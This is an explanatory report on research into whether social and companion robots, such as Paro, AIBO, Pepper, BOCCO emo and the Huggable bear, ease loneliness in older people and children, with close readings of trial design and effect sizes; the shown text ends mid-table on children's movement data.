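# Companionship from social robots, compared with voice assistants and chatbots

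## What are companion robots, and how is companionship measured?

A companion robot is a machine with a body, built mainly to keep someone company. Some look like pets, people or table lamps. Researchers have tested them mostly with older people, as a remedy for loneliness. Smart speakers and phone chatbots are cheaper. A smart speaker answers questions aloud, and a chatbot will converse for as long as its user likes. Advocates of companion robots argue that a body, emotional expression and natural speech make them better company than chatbots or connected devices (household objects with an internet connection, such as smart speakers).

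Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, make a cautious version of this claim about older people. They suggest that gaze, movement and displays of feeling may lead people to treat a robot as someone rather than something, which may strengthen the sense of company. They add that it is unclear which features of a machine create that sense. Whether the claim holds depends a good deal on the definitions of "robot" and "company".

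### Robots, speakers and chatbots

A social robot is a physical machine that interacts with people through speech, movement, facial expression or touch. In *Friends from the Future*, Gasteiger, Loveys and colleagues (2021) also require that it perceive its surroundings and act in them on its own. A companion robot is a social robot meant to provide company. Companion robots come in roughly three shapes: pet-like, humanoid and tabletop. The best-known pet-like robot is Paro, a furry baby harp seal with a heater inside for body warmth, and a newer one is LOVOT, which the Japanese company Groove X created in 2019. Nao is a small humanoid with arms and legs that talks and gestures. ElliQ sits on a table and talks with its owner, and its developers present it as a robot to alleviate loneliness.

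Companion robots differ from one another about as much as they differ from a smart speaker. Paro has fur to stroke but doesn't speak, while ElliQ talks but isn't cuddly. A good result for Paro is evidence about touch and movement, but a buyer can learn little from it about conversation.

This report compares social robots with two kinds of software, voice assistants and chatbots. A voice assistant such as Alexa answers spoken requests, usually through a smart speaker with no face or moving body. A chatbot converses by text or voice through a phone or computer. Some programs add an animated face or figure on the screen, which researchers call virtual embodiment to distinguish it from the physical embodiment of a robot in the room. Gasteiger and colleagues group chatbots and screen characters as "computer agents".

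Much of the research is older than the machines now on sale. Current chatbots and some robots use large language models, which are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that can hold open-ended conversations. Satake and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2024 and found 17 that measured older people's loneliness or mood before and after they used a talking machine. Nine used robots and eight used voice assistants, chatbots or screen characters. Only one of the 17 used a large language model.

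### Four routes to less loneliness

A machine can reduce loneliness by keeping someone company or by helping them connect with other people. Gasteiger and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of robots and computer agents, with 632 older participants, and sorted them by how the machine was supposed to help. In 20 studies (69%), it acted as a direct companion. In 12 (41%), it encouraged contact with other people, in three (10%) it connected participants with people far away, and in one (3%) it reminded them about social events. The percentages add up to more than 100% because seven studies used two of these approaches.

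The claim that robots provide companionship refers to direct companionship, from the robot itself. People stroked and groomed the robot, slept beside it, held it while they watched television, or talked to it even when it didn't reply. Some said it helped to have the robot "waiting" for them at home. Having a body seems to matter, but Gasteiger and colleagues also found that some people felt companionship with characters that existed only on a screen.

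A robot can also act as a catalyst, giving people who had little to say to each other something to talk about. In a care home, a resident might show Paro, the robotic seal, to a neighbour, or a nurse might stop to ask its name. In group sessions with Paro, residents joined the conversation without having the robot on their laps. One research team attributed the entire fall in loneliness to this extra conversation between people rather than to the robot's own company. A robot can help in this way without being good company, as long as people want to talk about it. Eleven of the 12 catalyst studies used robots, but this is weak evidence that a physical body helps, because robots appeared in 25 of all 29 studies and computer agents in only five.

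It is harder to see what a robot's body adds for the other two routes. Giraff and Double, the robots in two of the three long-distance studies, provide video calls, which a tablet can also do. In a separate study, which Gasteiger and colleagues count under direct companionship, users of the iRobi robot made little use of its Skype function because most already had other ways to reach their families online. The SYMPARTNER robot reminded its users of social engagements, which any smart speaker can also do.

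The percentages show how often researchers tried each route, and the studies differed too much for Gasteiger and colleagues to rank the routes by success. In *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness*, Masi, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared four strategies and found that, among randomised studies, the most successful programmes addressed "maladaptive social cognition", meaning habits of thought such as expecting others to reject you. Programmes that offered companionship or occasions to meet people, the two main things that robots supply, did less well. Gasteiger and colleagues found no machine that addressed these habits of thought.

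### Liking a device, feeling accompanied and being less lonely

Studies of companion robots often conflate liking a device, feeling accompanied by it, and being less lonely after some weeks of living with it. A person can like a device without feeling accompanied by it, or feel accompanied by it without becoming less lonely.

Liking is the easiest to measure but the weakest evidence of companionship. Four studies in Gasteiger's review used surveys of acceptability and attitudes as a sign that a relationship had formed. But the older people interviewed for *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* seemed comfortable talking about their emotions with a robot and still mostly doubted that it could make anyone less lonely; one called it "a plastic thing".

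A feeling of company is a more relevant measure. *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults* reports interviews with five single women who each spent a week at home with LOVOT and described its presence as comforting. The interviews are credible evidence of how the week felt, but they do not show whether the women were less lonely by the end of it. Gasteiger and colleagues describe a study of AlwaysOn, a system that researchers tested both as a robot and as a screen character. It made no significant difference to loneliness scores, although some users said in interviews that it had kept them company. The sample was small, so the study may have missed a real effect. In another study, a woman felt worse while she was using a conversational agent because it made her notice that she lacked friends. Attachment is no better as a substitute for measuring loneliness, since people can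 be sad when researchers take a robot away even if it had not made them less lonely.

### How researchers measure loneliness

Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. It differs from social isolation, which depends on how much contact a person has. Masi and colleagues note that someone may be lonely in a crowd or content while alone. A robot doesn't increase the number of people in someone's life unless it acts as a catalyst or channel for contact with others, so direct companionship has to address the feeling of loneliness.

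Researchers usually use the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 questions, such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?", and people answer each from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores for the nine positively worded questions, then add up all 20 to get a total from 20 to 80, with higher totals meaning greater loneliness. *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (Russell, 1996) found that the items agree closely with one another. It also found that people's scores a year apart correlate at 0.73, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank, so the scale measures something fairly lasting.

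Researchers do not agree on the score at which a person counts as lonely. *Frailty Assessment and Its Impact on Loneliness among Older Adults* treats anything above 43 as high loneliness, but *Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students* uses a cutoff of 60, so a person who scores 50 is very lonely in one study and normal in the other. Averages are a better guide than cutoffs. In the online survey used in *Loneliness and diurnal cortisol levels during COVID-19 lockdown*, people who were married or in a relationship averaged about 37, and divorced or widowed people averaged about 45. Many robot studies use shorter versions of the scale, some with only three questions, and raw totals from different versions are not comparable.

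The UCLA scale measures general loneliness, the kind that lasts. State loneliness is what a person feels now, and researchers usually measure it with a single question. *Identifying daily-living features related to loneliness* had participants rate how lonely they felt at that moment on a slider from 0 to 10, five times a day. The two kinds are only loosely related. *Loneliness as a Predictor of Blunted Heart Rate Variability Responses* used the UCLA questions to measure the same people's loneliness over the past 24 hours and over the past five years, and the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.38. Half an hour with a robot could therefore ease someone's loneliness that afternoon without changing their general loneliness.

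### How to read a trial

Suppose researchers recruit 100 lonely older people and randomly give 50 of them a robot pet and the other 50 a plush toy of the same size. This is a randomised controlled trial because people are assigned to the groups by chance. The toy is an active control, which brings similar visits and attention without the robotics. Everyone fills in the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale at the start and again after eight weeks.

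| Group | Average at start | Average after eight weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pet | 45 | 40 | −5 |
| Plush toy | 45 | 43 | −2 |

The robot's effect is the 3-point difference between the groups at the end, not the 5 points by which its owners improved. To compare studies that use different questionnaires, researchers divide such a difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. The standard deviation on this scale is often about 10, which makes the standardised effect size 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Three points is also a little over a third of the gap between partnered people and divorced or widowed people in the lockdown survey.

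With only 50 people in each group, luck could have produced much of that difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average effect. This interval includes zero, so the robot may do no better than the toy. With four times as many participants and the same difference, the interval would narrow to about 0.1 to 0.5.

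Suppose next that ten care homes each run a trial, and that the pooled average effect is 0.3, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.5. The average benefit is fairly certain, but the robot may do well in one home and badly in another. If the true effects vary between homes with a standard deviation of 0.3, the prediction interval, which is the range in which the true effect in an eleventh home should fall, runs from about −0.4 to 1.0. A manager deciding whether to buy a robot needs the prediction interval.

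*Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, 2026) pooled seven randomised trials of apps, video calls and other technology, including one trial with a robot. The average effect was −0.21 (a negative number means less loneliness), with a confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.17 and a prediction interval from −1.14 to 0.63. The wider prediction interval suggests that a new programme might reduce loneliness a great deal or increase it somewhat.

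Random assignment can produce unequal groups, especially in small trials. Meier included one robot trial, which 34 residents of a New Zealand hospital and rest home completed. On the UCLA scale, the group with the seal robot went from 36.4 to 32.2, while the group with standard activities went from 31.7 to 33.9. Meier compared these changes and obtained a very large effect of −1.05. Comparing only the final scores gives an effect of less than 0.2 in the robot's favour.

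### Studies without a comparison group

Without the plush toys for comparison, the researchers in the invented trial would report a fall of 5 points, an effect of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Part of the difference is regression to the mean. Loneliness fluctuates, and people tend to volunteer for help when it is high. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes the same pattern in patients, who enrol when their symptoms peak and then drift back to their own average regardless of treatment. Admitting only people above a certain score has a similar effect.

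Attention from researchers may explain more of the benefit. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014) note in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption* that people in the control groups of alcohol trials commonly drink less by the end. This suggests that questions about drinking may be enough to change it, though regression to the mean could explain some of the drop. Participants in a robot study also answer questions, and researchers visit to install the robot and call to ask how it is going. Some of the benefit may also be a novelty effect, which comes from a device being new and fades with use. A comparison group does not fully remove this effect, because a plush toy is less novel than a robot. Only a long follow-up will show whether the benefit lasts.

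How much all this inflates results is less certain than textbooks imply. Masi and colleagues found larger average effects in before-and-after studies of loneliness programmes than in randomised ones. A much larger review, *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), found the reverse, with an average effect of −0.38 across 118 single-group studies and −0.50 across 122 randomised trials. Comparison groups are still needed, because the two sets of studies may have tested different mixes of treatment, and a change within one group is a different measure from a difference between two. But the result is evidence against reducing the effect reported by every uncontrolled study by a fixed amount.

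The figures that favour robots over other devices come from uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons. Satake and colleagues had too few usable comparison groups, so they pooled the changes in people who had received a device. Loneliness fell by 0.48 standard deviations in four robot studies and by 0.27 in six studies of voice assistants, chatbots and screen characters. The confidence interval for robots, 0.02 to 0.94, contains the entire interval for the other devices, 0.17 to 0.37. Satake and colleagues treat the difference as a hypothesis for others to test.

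## Do social robots make older people less lonely?

Companion robots have probably made some older people a little less lonely. Most of the evidence comes from four controlled trials. In three, loneliness fell further among people who had a robot than among those who did not. In the fourth, the difference also favoured the robot group but could easily have been due to chance. But in the first three trials, people provided part of the company: a researcher brought the robot to the resident's room, care-home staff led the sessions, or trained operators wrote the robot's replies. A fifth, much larger trial compared a working robot with the same robot switched off, but it did not measure loneliness.

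### A robot dog and a robot seal in care homes

*Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes* (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008) compared a living dog with AIBO, a Sony robot dog that looked more like a cartoon than an animal. One group of residents saw the dog for half an hour a week, another saw AIBO, and a third saw neither. After about seven weeks, both visited groups had become less lonely compared with the third group, and the difference between the effects of the dog and the robot was not statistically significant.

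The trial was too small to show that AIBO is as good as Sparky. With 38 residents in three groups, about 13 in each, it could easily have missed a difference of 7 or 8 points on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale, assuming the usual spread of scores. That is about the gap between partnered people and divorced or widowed people in the lockdown survey.

A bigger problem is that a researcher came with the robot. Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008), which carries Saint Louis University's account of the study, describes how Marian Banks, one of the researchers, brought Sparky or AIBO into each resident's room. The third group had no visits from her or either dog. For a resident who spends much of the week alone, half an hour with a friendly researcher may be enough to lower a loneliness score by a few points.

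Two of the researchers had already tried to separate these influences, using living dogs. Banks and Banks (2005), in *The effects of group and individual animal-assisted therapy on loneliness*, randomly assigned residents to see a dog either alone or with other residents. Individual visits reduced loneliness more, which is evidence against the idea that the dog helped mainly by getting residents to talk to one another. But residents who saw the dog alone presumably also got more attention from its handler, which may have caused the difference.

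Another finding from the AIBO study suggests that the robot may not fully explain the drop in loneliness. Residents became attached to both AIBO and Sparky, and AIBO scored lower only on questions about animal rights and welfare. Yet attachment did not correlate with the change in loneliness. If residents felt less lonely because they had bonded with AIBO, those most attached to it should have improved the most. The sample was too small to rule out a modest link, but Banks and colleagues concluded that attachment did not explain the benefit.

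In *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a review of 19 studies of robot pets in care homes, Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019) note that AIBO stayed in its cradle. It could wag its tail and respond, but it did not walk around the room. Hitti (2008) reported for CBS News that some residents and staff were reluctant to interact with AIBO at first, though most of this resistance faded.

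Accounts of the study differ on basic facts. Saint Louis University reported 38 residents in three homes over seven weeks. Abbott and colleagues list 42 residents over eight weeks and treat the trial as randomised. *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing*, another review, lists 42 residents in a single home and classes the trial as non-randomised. Dropouts might explain the different totals. The disagreement about randomisation matters more, because if residents were not randomly assigned to see AIBO, the groups may have differed from the start.

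In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) tested the seal robot Paro with 40 residents of a care facility in Auckland, New Zealand. Half attended hour-long sessions with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks. The others carried on with the home's normal activities, which included bus trips, crafts, films and bingo. These residents had company and something to do, which made them a tougher comparison for the robot than the unvisited group in the AIBO study. About half of the participants had some cognitive impairment, according to a later review, *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*.

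Loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the other residents. But the Paro group started nearly 5 points lonelier, according to Meier's figures for this trial, so some of the change may be regression to the mean. Neither group was especially lonely to begin with, as both averages were below the score of about 37 for people with partners in the lockdown survey.

The robot was only one part of the sessions, since staff led them, encouraged residents to pass Paro around, and had topics ready in case conversation dried up. Robinson and colleagues also compared how residents behaved with Paro and with the home's own dog. Residents talked to and touched Paro more than the dog, and more of them joined in conversation about it. This is good evidence that Paro can get a group talking, but it does not show that a seal robot is better company than a dog, because the researchers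 observed Paro in sessions devoted to it and the dog during general activities, where people had other things to attend to.

Reactions varied widely. One resident knew that Paro was an object but said "I can't help but love her", while others found the sessions boring. Participants knew whether they had received the robot, which could have influenced the answers used to score their loneliness. Abbott and colleagues judged that only one of the randomised trials in their review had dealt adequately with this problem.

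### What happens when Paro is switched off

The Auckland trial did not compare the robot with a plush toy. Four years later, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) did so in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, a study of 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. They randomised whole homes rather than individuals so that residents in one group would not come across the other group's seals. Residents in nine homes received a working Paro, those in ten received a Paro with its robotic features disabled, so that it was just a soft toy, and those in the remaining nine received their usual care.

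The procedure kept human involvement to a minimum. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave each resident the seal, recited a fixed introduction, left, and came back 15 minutes later to collect the seal. Earlier Paro studies had used a helper to encourage interaction, which made it hard to tell the robot's effect from the helper's. Assistants filmed the residents at intervals and measured how long they looked at the seal, talked, or showed pleasure, anger and other moods.

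Residents looked at the working Paro seal more than at the switched-off one (a medium difference of 0.61 standard deviations) and also talked more (a small difference of 0.29). Moyle and colleagues found no significant difference in mood or agitation between the two seal groups over the trial as a whole. The working Paro did slightly better than usual care on pleasure and agitation as coded from the videos. When care staff rated agitation on a questionnaire, the three groups did not differ, although many staff left the form incomplete.

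The weekly figures show a novelty effect, though not on every measure:

| Effect of the working Paro | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal, compared with the switched-off Paro | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Pleasure, compared with the switched-off Paro | 0.59 | not significant | not significant |
| Pleasure, compared with usual care | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Residents still found the working robot more interesting than the toy, but by the fifth week it gave them little extra pleasure. Five weeks after the sessions ended, little benefit remained. Moyle and colleagues point out that longer and more frequent sessions might have had a different effect, but they did not test this.

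In weeks 1 and 5, residents with the working Paro showed slightly more anger than those in usual care. In the videos, this anger came from a small group who objected to being interrupted, to other residents handling Paro, or to the assistant taking it away.

Moyle and colleagues did not measure loneliness, and many of their participants would have struggled with a 20-item questionnaire. Their trial is still relevant because it included a toy group. If they had compared the robot only with usual care, they would have credited its robotics with improvements in pleasure and agitation that they could not distinguish from the toy's. They concluded that a soft toy may be a reasonable choice where money is short. The AIBO and Auckland trials had no toy group, so a toy, or the person who brought it, might have produced part of their effect on loneliness.

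Later papers have not filled this gap. Several report on the same Queensland residents, including their sleep and the cost of the programme. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, count these residents as one group of 415 people. A newer trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (2026), compared one Paro session a week with three among 85 people with dementia in group homes. More frequent sessions reduced the burden on caregivers. The trial also measured behaviour, but not loneliness.

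### A talking robot without a human helper

Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, can hold a conversation, which AIBO and Paro cannot. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested it with residents of eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Each resident in the robot groups had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. Pepper stayed in one spot near the resident and could talk, play music and videos, offer games, and place calls to relatives. No hidden operator controlled it. Residents used it on their own after a first training session, although researchers watched by video from nearby in case something went wrong.

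The researchers mainly wanted to know whether Pepper should adapt to a resident's culture. One version of the software knew each person's cultural background from the start. It might greet an English resident with a wave and bring up football or the Second World War. A more basic version guessed, and might bow to the same resident and ask about sumo wrestling. Both versions learned from the residents' answers. A third group of residents had no robot.

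The 33 people who finished answered eight questions from the UCLA scale, for a total between 8 and 32:

| Group | Number of people | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper, culturally adapted | 12 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| Pepper, basic version | 11 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
| No robot | 10 | 15.7 | 16.5 |

Loneliness fell slightly with either version of Pepper and rose slightly without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. It fell more with the basic robot, perhaps because that group started out the loneliest and so had the most room to improve. A University of Bedfordshire press release, *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people*, described "a small but positive impact on loneliness", which is a more confident claim than the published paper supports.

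The trial also doesn't show that Pepper has no effect on loneliness. In the two Pepper groups combined, loneliness fell by about 1.9 points relative to the group without a robot. That is roughly 0.37 standard deviations, which would be a worthwhile benefit if it were real. A trial comparing 23 people with ten will miss a true effect of that size most of the time. Papadopoulos and colleagues had only two robots to share among all the homes, and they acknowledge that the sample was too small for a firm test.

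Papadopoulos and colleagues' strongest positive result was for emotional wellbeing. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores rose from 83 to 89 among residents with the culturally adapted Pepper, but fell from 83 to 68 among the ten residents without a robot. Most of the difference came from that decline. The researchers suggest that some residents without a robot may have been disappointed to see others receive one. This problem affects any trial that offers an attractive machine to one group and nothing to the other, and it could also inflate a robot's apparent effect on loneliness.

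Many residents did not want a robot or didn't have the energy for one. Of the 99 who were eligible for the trial, 45 agreed to take part, and 12 of those left before the end. The most common reason for refusing was tiredness. Only three people objected to having robots in care homes at all.

### A robot that spoke for human operators

Most companion robots are marketed to people who live alone, and results from care homes may not apply to them. Care-home residents have neighbours and staff who can join in with Paro, whereas people who live alone can share a robot only with visitors.

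The main trial with older people took place in and around Tokyo. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) randomly assigned 73 people aged 65 or over who lived alone to spend four weeks either with a small robot called BOCCO emo or without any new service. Those without a robot could borrow one afterwards. Sixty-eight people completed the study, 34 in each group. Their average age was 82, and 94% were women.

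Trained human operators wrote BOCCO emo's side of the conversation. When a participant spoke to the robot about her day or her worries, it sent the recording to an operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply suited to her, and the robot read it aloud. Operators worked in shifts so that someone was available day and night, so a participant dealt with different people at different times. Relatives could also type messages on a phone for the robot to speak. The automatic parts were reminders about meals, medicines and appointments, morning and evening messages, and quizzes.

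Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day with this service, where an exchange is one message in each direction. Half of them had about four or fewer.

On the full UCLA scale, average loneliness fell from 41.2 to 37.4 in the robot group and from 39.3 to 38.9 in the other. After rounding, it fell 3.1 points more in the robot group (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9), a small effect of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Psychological wellbeing also improved more in the robot group. Depression, self-rated health, laughter and trust in other people did not change significantly.

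In the Tokyo trial, the robot group started 2 points lonelier than the comparison group, as the Paro group in Auckland had. This is less worrying in Tokyo because the imbalance was smaller and the sample was twice as large. Scores in the comparison group also barely changed over the month, so there is little sign of people drifting back towards an average.

Murayama and Takase had planned the trial to detect a 7-point difference, a figure they took from the Auckland results. Their confidence interval excludes an effect that large. They suggest that Japanese people may suppress negative feelings more than Westerners do, or that group life in a care home amplifies a robot's effect. Another explanation is that the earlier trials overestimated the effect. Small trials that report success tend to do this, because a small trial reaches statistical significance only when it finds a large difference.

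The result is hard to apply to other robots because human operators wrote BOCCO emo's replies. The trial compared people who could send a message at any hour and get a thoughtful answer from a person with people who could not. Access to such answers would probably affect loneliness whatever machine read them out. The trial could not show what BOCCO emo itself contributed, because it had no group that received the operators' replies by phone or whose robot wrote its own replies.

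Participants in the Tokyo trial seem to have known that people were involved in the robot's replies, unlike in a Wizard of Oz study, where a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe acts by itself. Participants commented that the exchanges felt authentic because the words came from human operators rather than AI. One 90-year-old woman said that talking to a robot can feel mechanical, but that conversation with BOCCO resembled talking to a person. Murayama and Takase argue that their findings probably extend to fully automatic robots, because users of those robots describe similar experiences. This argument is weak because users can describe two robots in similar ways even if the robots affect loneliness differently. A large language model could now write replies much like the operators', but knowing that a person has listened may be part of the benefit.

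The robot did not lead to more contact with friends and relatives. Both groups stayed at about 37 contacts a month, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a change of several contacts either way. A few participants said that BOCCO gave them something to talk about with friends, or that they enjoyed hearing from grandchildren through it. Most of the benefit, if it was real, probably came from the exchanges with the operators and from having the robot in the home. An 84-year-old woman said the robot made her feel calm, "as if I had a companion".

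The trial also had more common weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in. SECOM, the security company that helped provide the service, also funded the trial, and its staff handed out the questionnaires when they installed and removed the robots. Participants filled in the forms themselves, and SECOM had no part in the analysis, but people may answer more favourably when the company's staff hand them the forms. The trial ended when the robots were removed, so it cannot show whether the benefit would have lasted after the novelty wore off.

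The participants were also only mildly lonely. To qualify, they needed 6 points out of 12 on a three-question version of the UCLA scale, which someone could get by answering "rarely" to all three. Their average on the full scale was only a few points above that of partnered people in the lockdown survey. The trial therefore provides little evidence about severe loneliness and almost none about men.

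### Robots already in people's homes

In South Korea, older people who live alone can have a Hyodol, a soft talking doll in the shape of a child. Because people can both hold it and talk to it, even a clear benefit wouldn't show which of the two had helped. *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (*Journal of Applied Gerontology*, July 2026) examined AI care robots among older South Koreans living alone. The researchers collected scores first, then gathered people's accounts to explain them. Such accounts can explain why one person talks to a robot every morning and another leaves it in a cupboard, but they cannot replace a comparison group.

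When the University of Texas Medical Branch announced a new study in October, it repeated a well-known figure about ElliQ, a tabletop robot now in thousands of American homes: 95% of "program participants" reported decreased loneliness (UTMB, 2026). It also said that 75% felt more socially connected. UTMB attributes both figures to Intuition Robotics, the company that makes ElliQ, so they are a company's claims about its own users. The announcement does not identify the programme, the wording of the question, the number of people who answered or any comparison group. It also does not link the figures to New York State's ElliQ programme, which people often cite as proof that the robot works.

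The figure also leaves out how much each person improved. A drop in score from 60 to 59 counts the same as a drop from 60 to 40. And many people improve without a robot. If the changes in the Tokyo trial followed a bell curve, their average and spread imply that roughly half of the people who received nothing ended the month with a lower loneliness score, compared with about 70% of those who had BOCCO emo. Without a comparison group, the whole 70% would have seemed to be due to the robot.

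The question may account for much of the gap between 70% and 95%. A survey that asks people whether they feel less lonely since ElliQ arrived invites them to judge whether the device has helped, whereas filling in the UCLA scale twice does not. Someone who has received an expensive robot may be inclined to say yes. People who gave up on the robot may also never have answered.

A second New York result has been circulating since August. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, an article in *Fortune* (Osmonbekov, 2026), mentions a pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older New Yorkers used an "AI chatbot" and loneliness declined. This may be the ElliQ programme, since ElliQ also converses with older people, but the article names neither the device nor the organisation that ran the pilot. Until the device is known, the pilot should not be counted as a second success for ElliQ or as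 a success for chatbots. The article also mentions no comparison group.

The new UTMB study will place ElliQ in the homes of people aged 65 and over for about eight weeks. Its leader, Melissa Morrow, wants to learn how people use the robot, what they find helpful and what does not fit into their day. She could learn all of this without finding out whether ElliQ reduces loneliness.

Manufacturers have also been involved in research on simpler robots. *Robotic Pet Use Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* describes a collaboration between the robotic pet maker Joy for All, the insurer UnitedHealth Group and AARP, an American organisation for older people. The project recruited people who had previously reported being lonely. Some of them would probably have become less lonely anyway (regression to the mean), and this could easily be mistaken for an effect of the pets.

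### Why some trials found a benefit

The five trials differ in almost every respect, including how long people spent with the robot and how much human help came with it:

| Trial | Longest possible time with the robot | Human involvement | Loneliness compared with the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and colleagues, AIBO | About 4 hours | Researcher brought the robot | Significantly lower |
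| Robinson and colleagues, Paro | 24 hours | Staff led group sessions | Significantly larger fall |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, Pepper | 18 hours | Training, then private use | No significant difference |
| Murayama and Takase, BOCCO emo | Four weeks at home | Operators wrote the replies | 3.1 points lower |
| Moyle and colleagues, Paro | 7.5 hours | Assistant handed over the robot and left | Not measured |

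Statistical significance is a poor way to sort these trials. Only the BOCCO emo result was significant, but the estimated benefit, relative to the spread of scores, was slightly larger in the Pepper trial (0.37) than in the BOCCO emo trial (about 0.3). The BOCCO emo trial could detect a smaller effect because it had twice as many people and a longer questionnaire. The two results are compatible, and both are consistent with a small benefit.

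Time with the robot does not explain the pattern. Residents who saw AIBO had at most four hours with it and became significantly less lonely, while residents with Pepper had up to 18 hours and did not. However, Pepper's trial was the shortest, and two weeks may be too little time to change scores on a scale that measures lasting loneliness. The ability to talk doesn't explain the pattern either. AIBO and Paro could not talk, and the one robot that talked without human help produced the least certain result.

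Human involvement fits the results better. In all three trials where loneliness fell significantly, the robot group got extra attention from a researcher, staff or operators. When Moyle and colleagues removed most of that attention and gave the comparison group the same soft seal, the working robot held people's interest better but had little other advantage. Five trials are too few to prove that human involvement reduced loneliness, especially as the Pepper trial was so small. Researchers could test this by having staff lead identical group sessions with a working Paro and a switched-off one. They would ask residents who can answer for themselves how lonely they are before, during and some months after the sessions.

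## Do social robots keep children company?

Children enjoy social robots, and some call a robot a friend. Studies with children rarely measure loneliness, so almost nothing is known about whether robots make lonely children less lonely. The best hospital trial found that sick children liked a robot bear more than a plush one, but there was much less difference between the robot and the same bear on a tablet. AI toys, which talk to children without a trained adult operating them, have weaker evidence of benefit and some serious faults.

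### What company means for a child

A three-year-old cannot answer the 20 questions of the UCLA loneliness scale, so researchers use other signs of company when they study young children. In hospitals, they measure comfort by whether the child's mood improves and fear or pain lessens. At home, they check whether the child keeps playing or reading with the robot. With autistic children, the aim is often to practise skills such as talking to other people.

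*Can social robots improve the hospital experience of children?* suggests judging hospital robots by outcomes such as anxiety, distress and cooperation. These outcomes matter on a ward, but a robot can improve any of them without making a child less lonely.

### A robot bear in hospital

Huggable is a robotic teddy bear from the MIT Media Lab. In *Social Robots for Hospitalized Children*, Logan, Breazeal and colleagues (2019) tested it with 54 patients aged 3 to 10 at Boston Children's Hospital. They randomly assigned each child to one session with the robot, an animated version of the bear on a tablet, or a plush bear. The groups had 18, 17 and 19 children respectively, according to *Social robots increase joy, decrease sadness in hospitalized pediatric patients* (Harlow and Ross, 2019).

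A child life specialist, whose job is to help young patients cope through play, sat outside the room and spoke through the robot bear in an electronically raised voice. The bear chatted about likes and dislikes, sang nursery rhymes and played I Spy. The tablet bear had the same gestures and the same kind of hidden operator, so comparing the two shows unusually clearly what a physical body adds.

The comparison with the plush bear is less clean. *Huggable* (Jeong, Breazeal and colleagues, 2017), a separate paper on the same trial, reports that a specialist also sat beside every child and worked the plush bear like a puppet for the children who had one. Children with the robot or the tablet therefore had two specialists entertaining them, while children with the plush bear had one.

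Logan and colleagues measured mood, anxiety and pain before and after the session. Children who met the robot reported more positive feelings than those who had the plush bear. The abstract includes no such advantage over the tablet. Software that analysed speech during the sessions rated talk with the robot as more joyful and agreeable than talk with the plush bear or the tablet. This is the trial's best evidence that the robot's physical body improved mood, although joyful talk during a game may not last once the robot is gone.

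*‘Huggable,’ a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress*, from Boston Children's Hospital, reports that 93% of the children who met the robot called it fun and 92% wanted to play with it again, compared with 75% and 63% for the plush bear. Answers about the tablet were similar to those about the robot. In groups this small, the gap between 93% and 75% is about three children. Signs of stress recorded by a wrist sensor did not differ significantly between the three groups.

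The hospital also says the researchers' analysis left out five of the 18 children assigned to the robot, because of technical faults, trouble with the wrist sensor or fear of the robot. Leaving out frightened children makes a robot look better than it would on an ordinary ward, where staff would have to deal with them.

### Did the robot hold children's attention better?

Jeong and colleagues let each child play for as long as they liked. Sessions were longest with the robot, then the tablet, then the plush bear (p < 0.001). The amount children talked followed the same order (p = 0.016), as did the amount their families talked (p = 0.001). A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the devices made no difference.

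These results are weaker evidence for the robot over the tablet than they appear. Jeong and colleagues gave the three groups the values −1, 0 and 1, with the tablet at 0, and tested for a steady trend. When groups are about equal in size, the estimated trend depends almost entirely on the difference between the two end groups, here the robot and the plush bear. The trend could therefore have been significant even if the tablet had matched the robot. A second test showed that the three groups were not all alike, but not which ones differed.

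The findings on movement are also less favourable than they first seem. MIT News reported that children with Huggable "got out of bed and moved around more". Jeong and colleagues had an observer rate movement from 0 (none) to 1 (very active), after excluding 17 children who were too tired to move much:

| Group | Beginning of session | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
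| Tablet | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Plush bear | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

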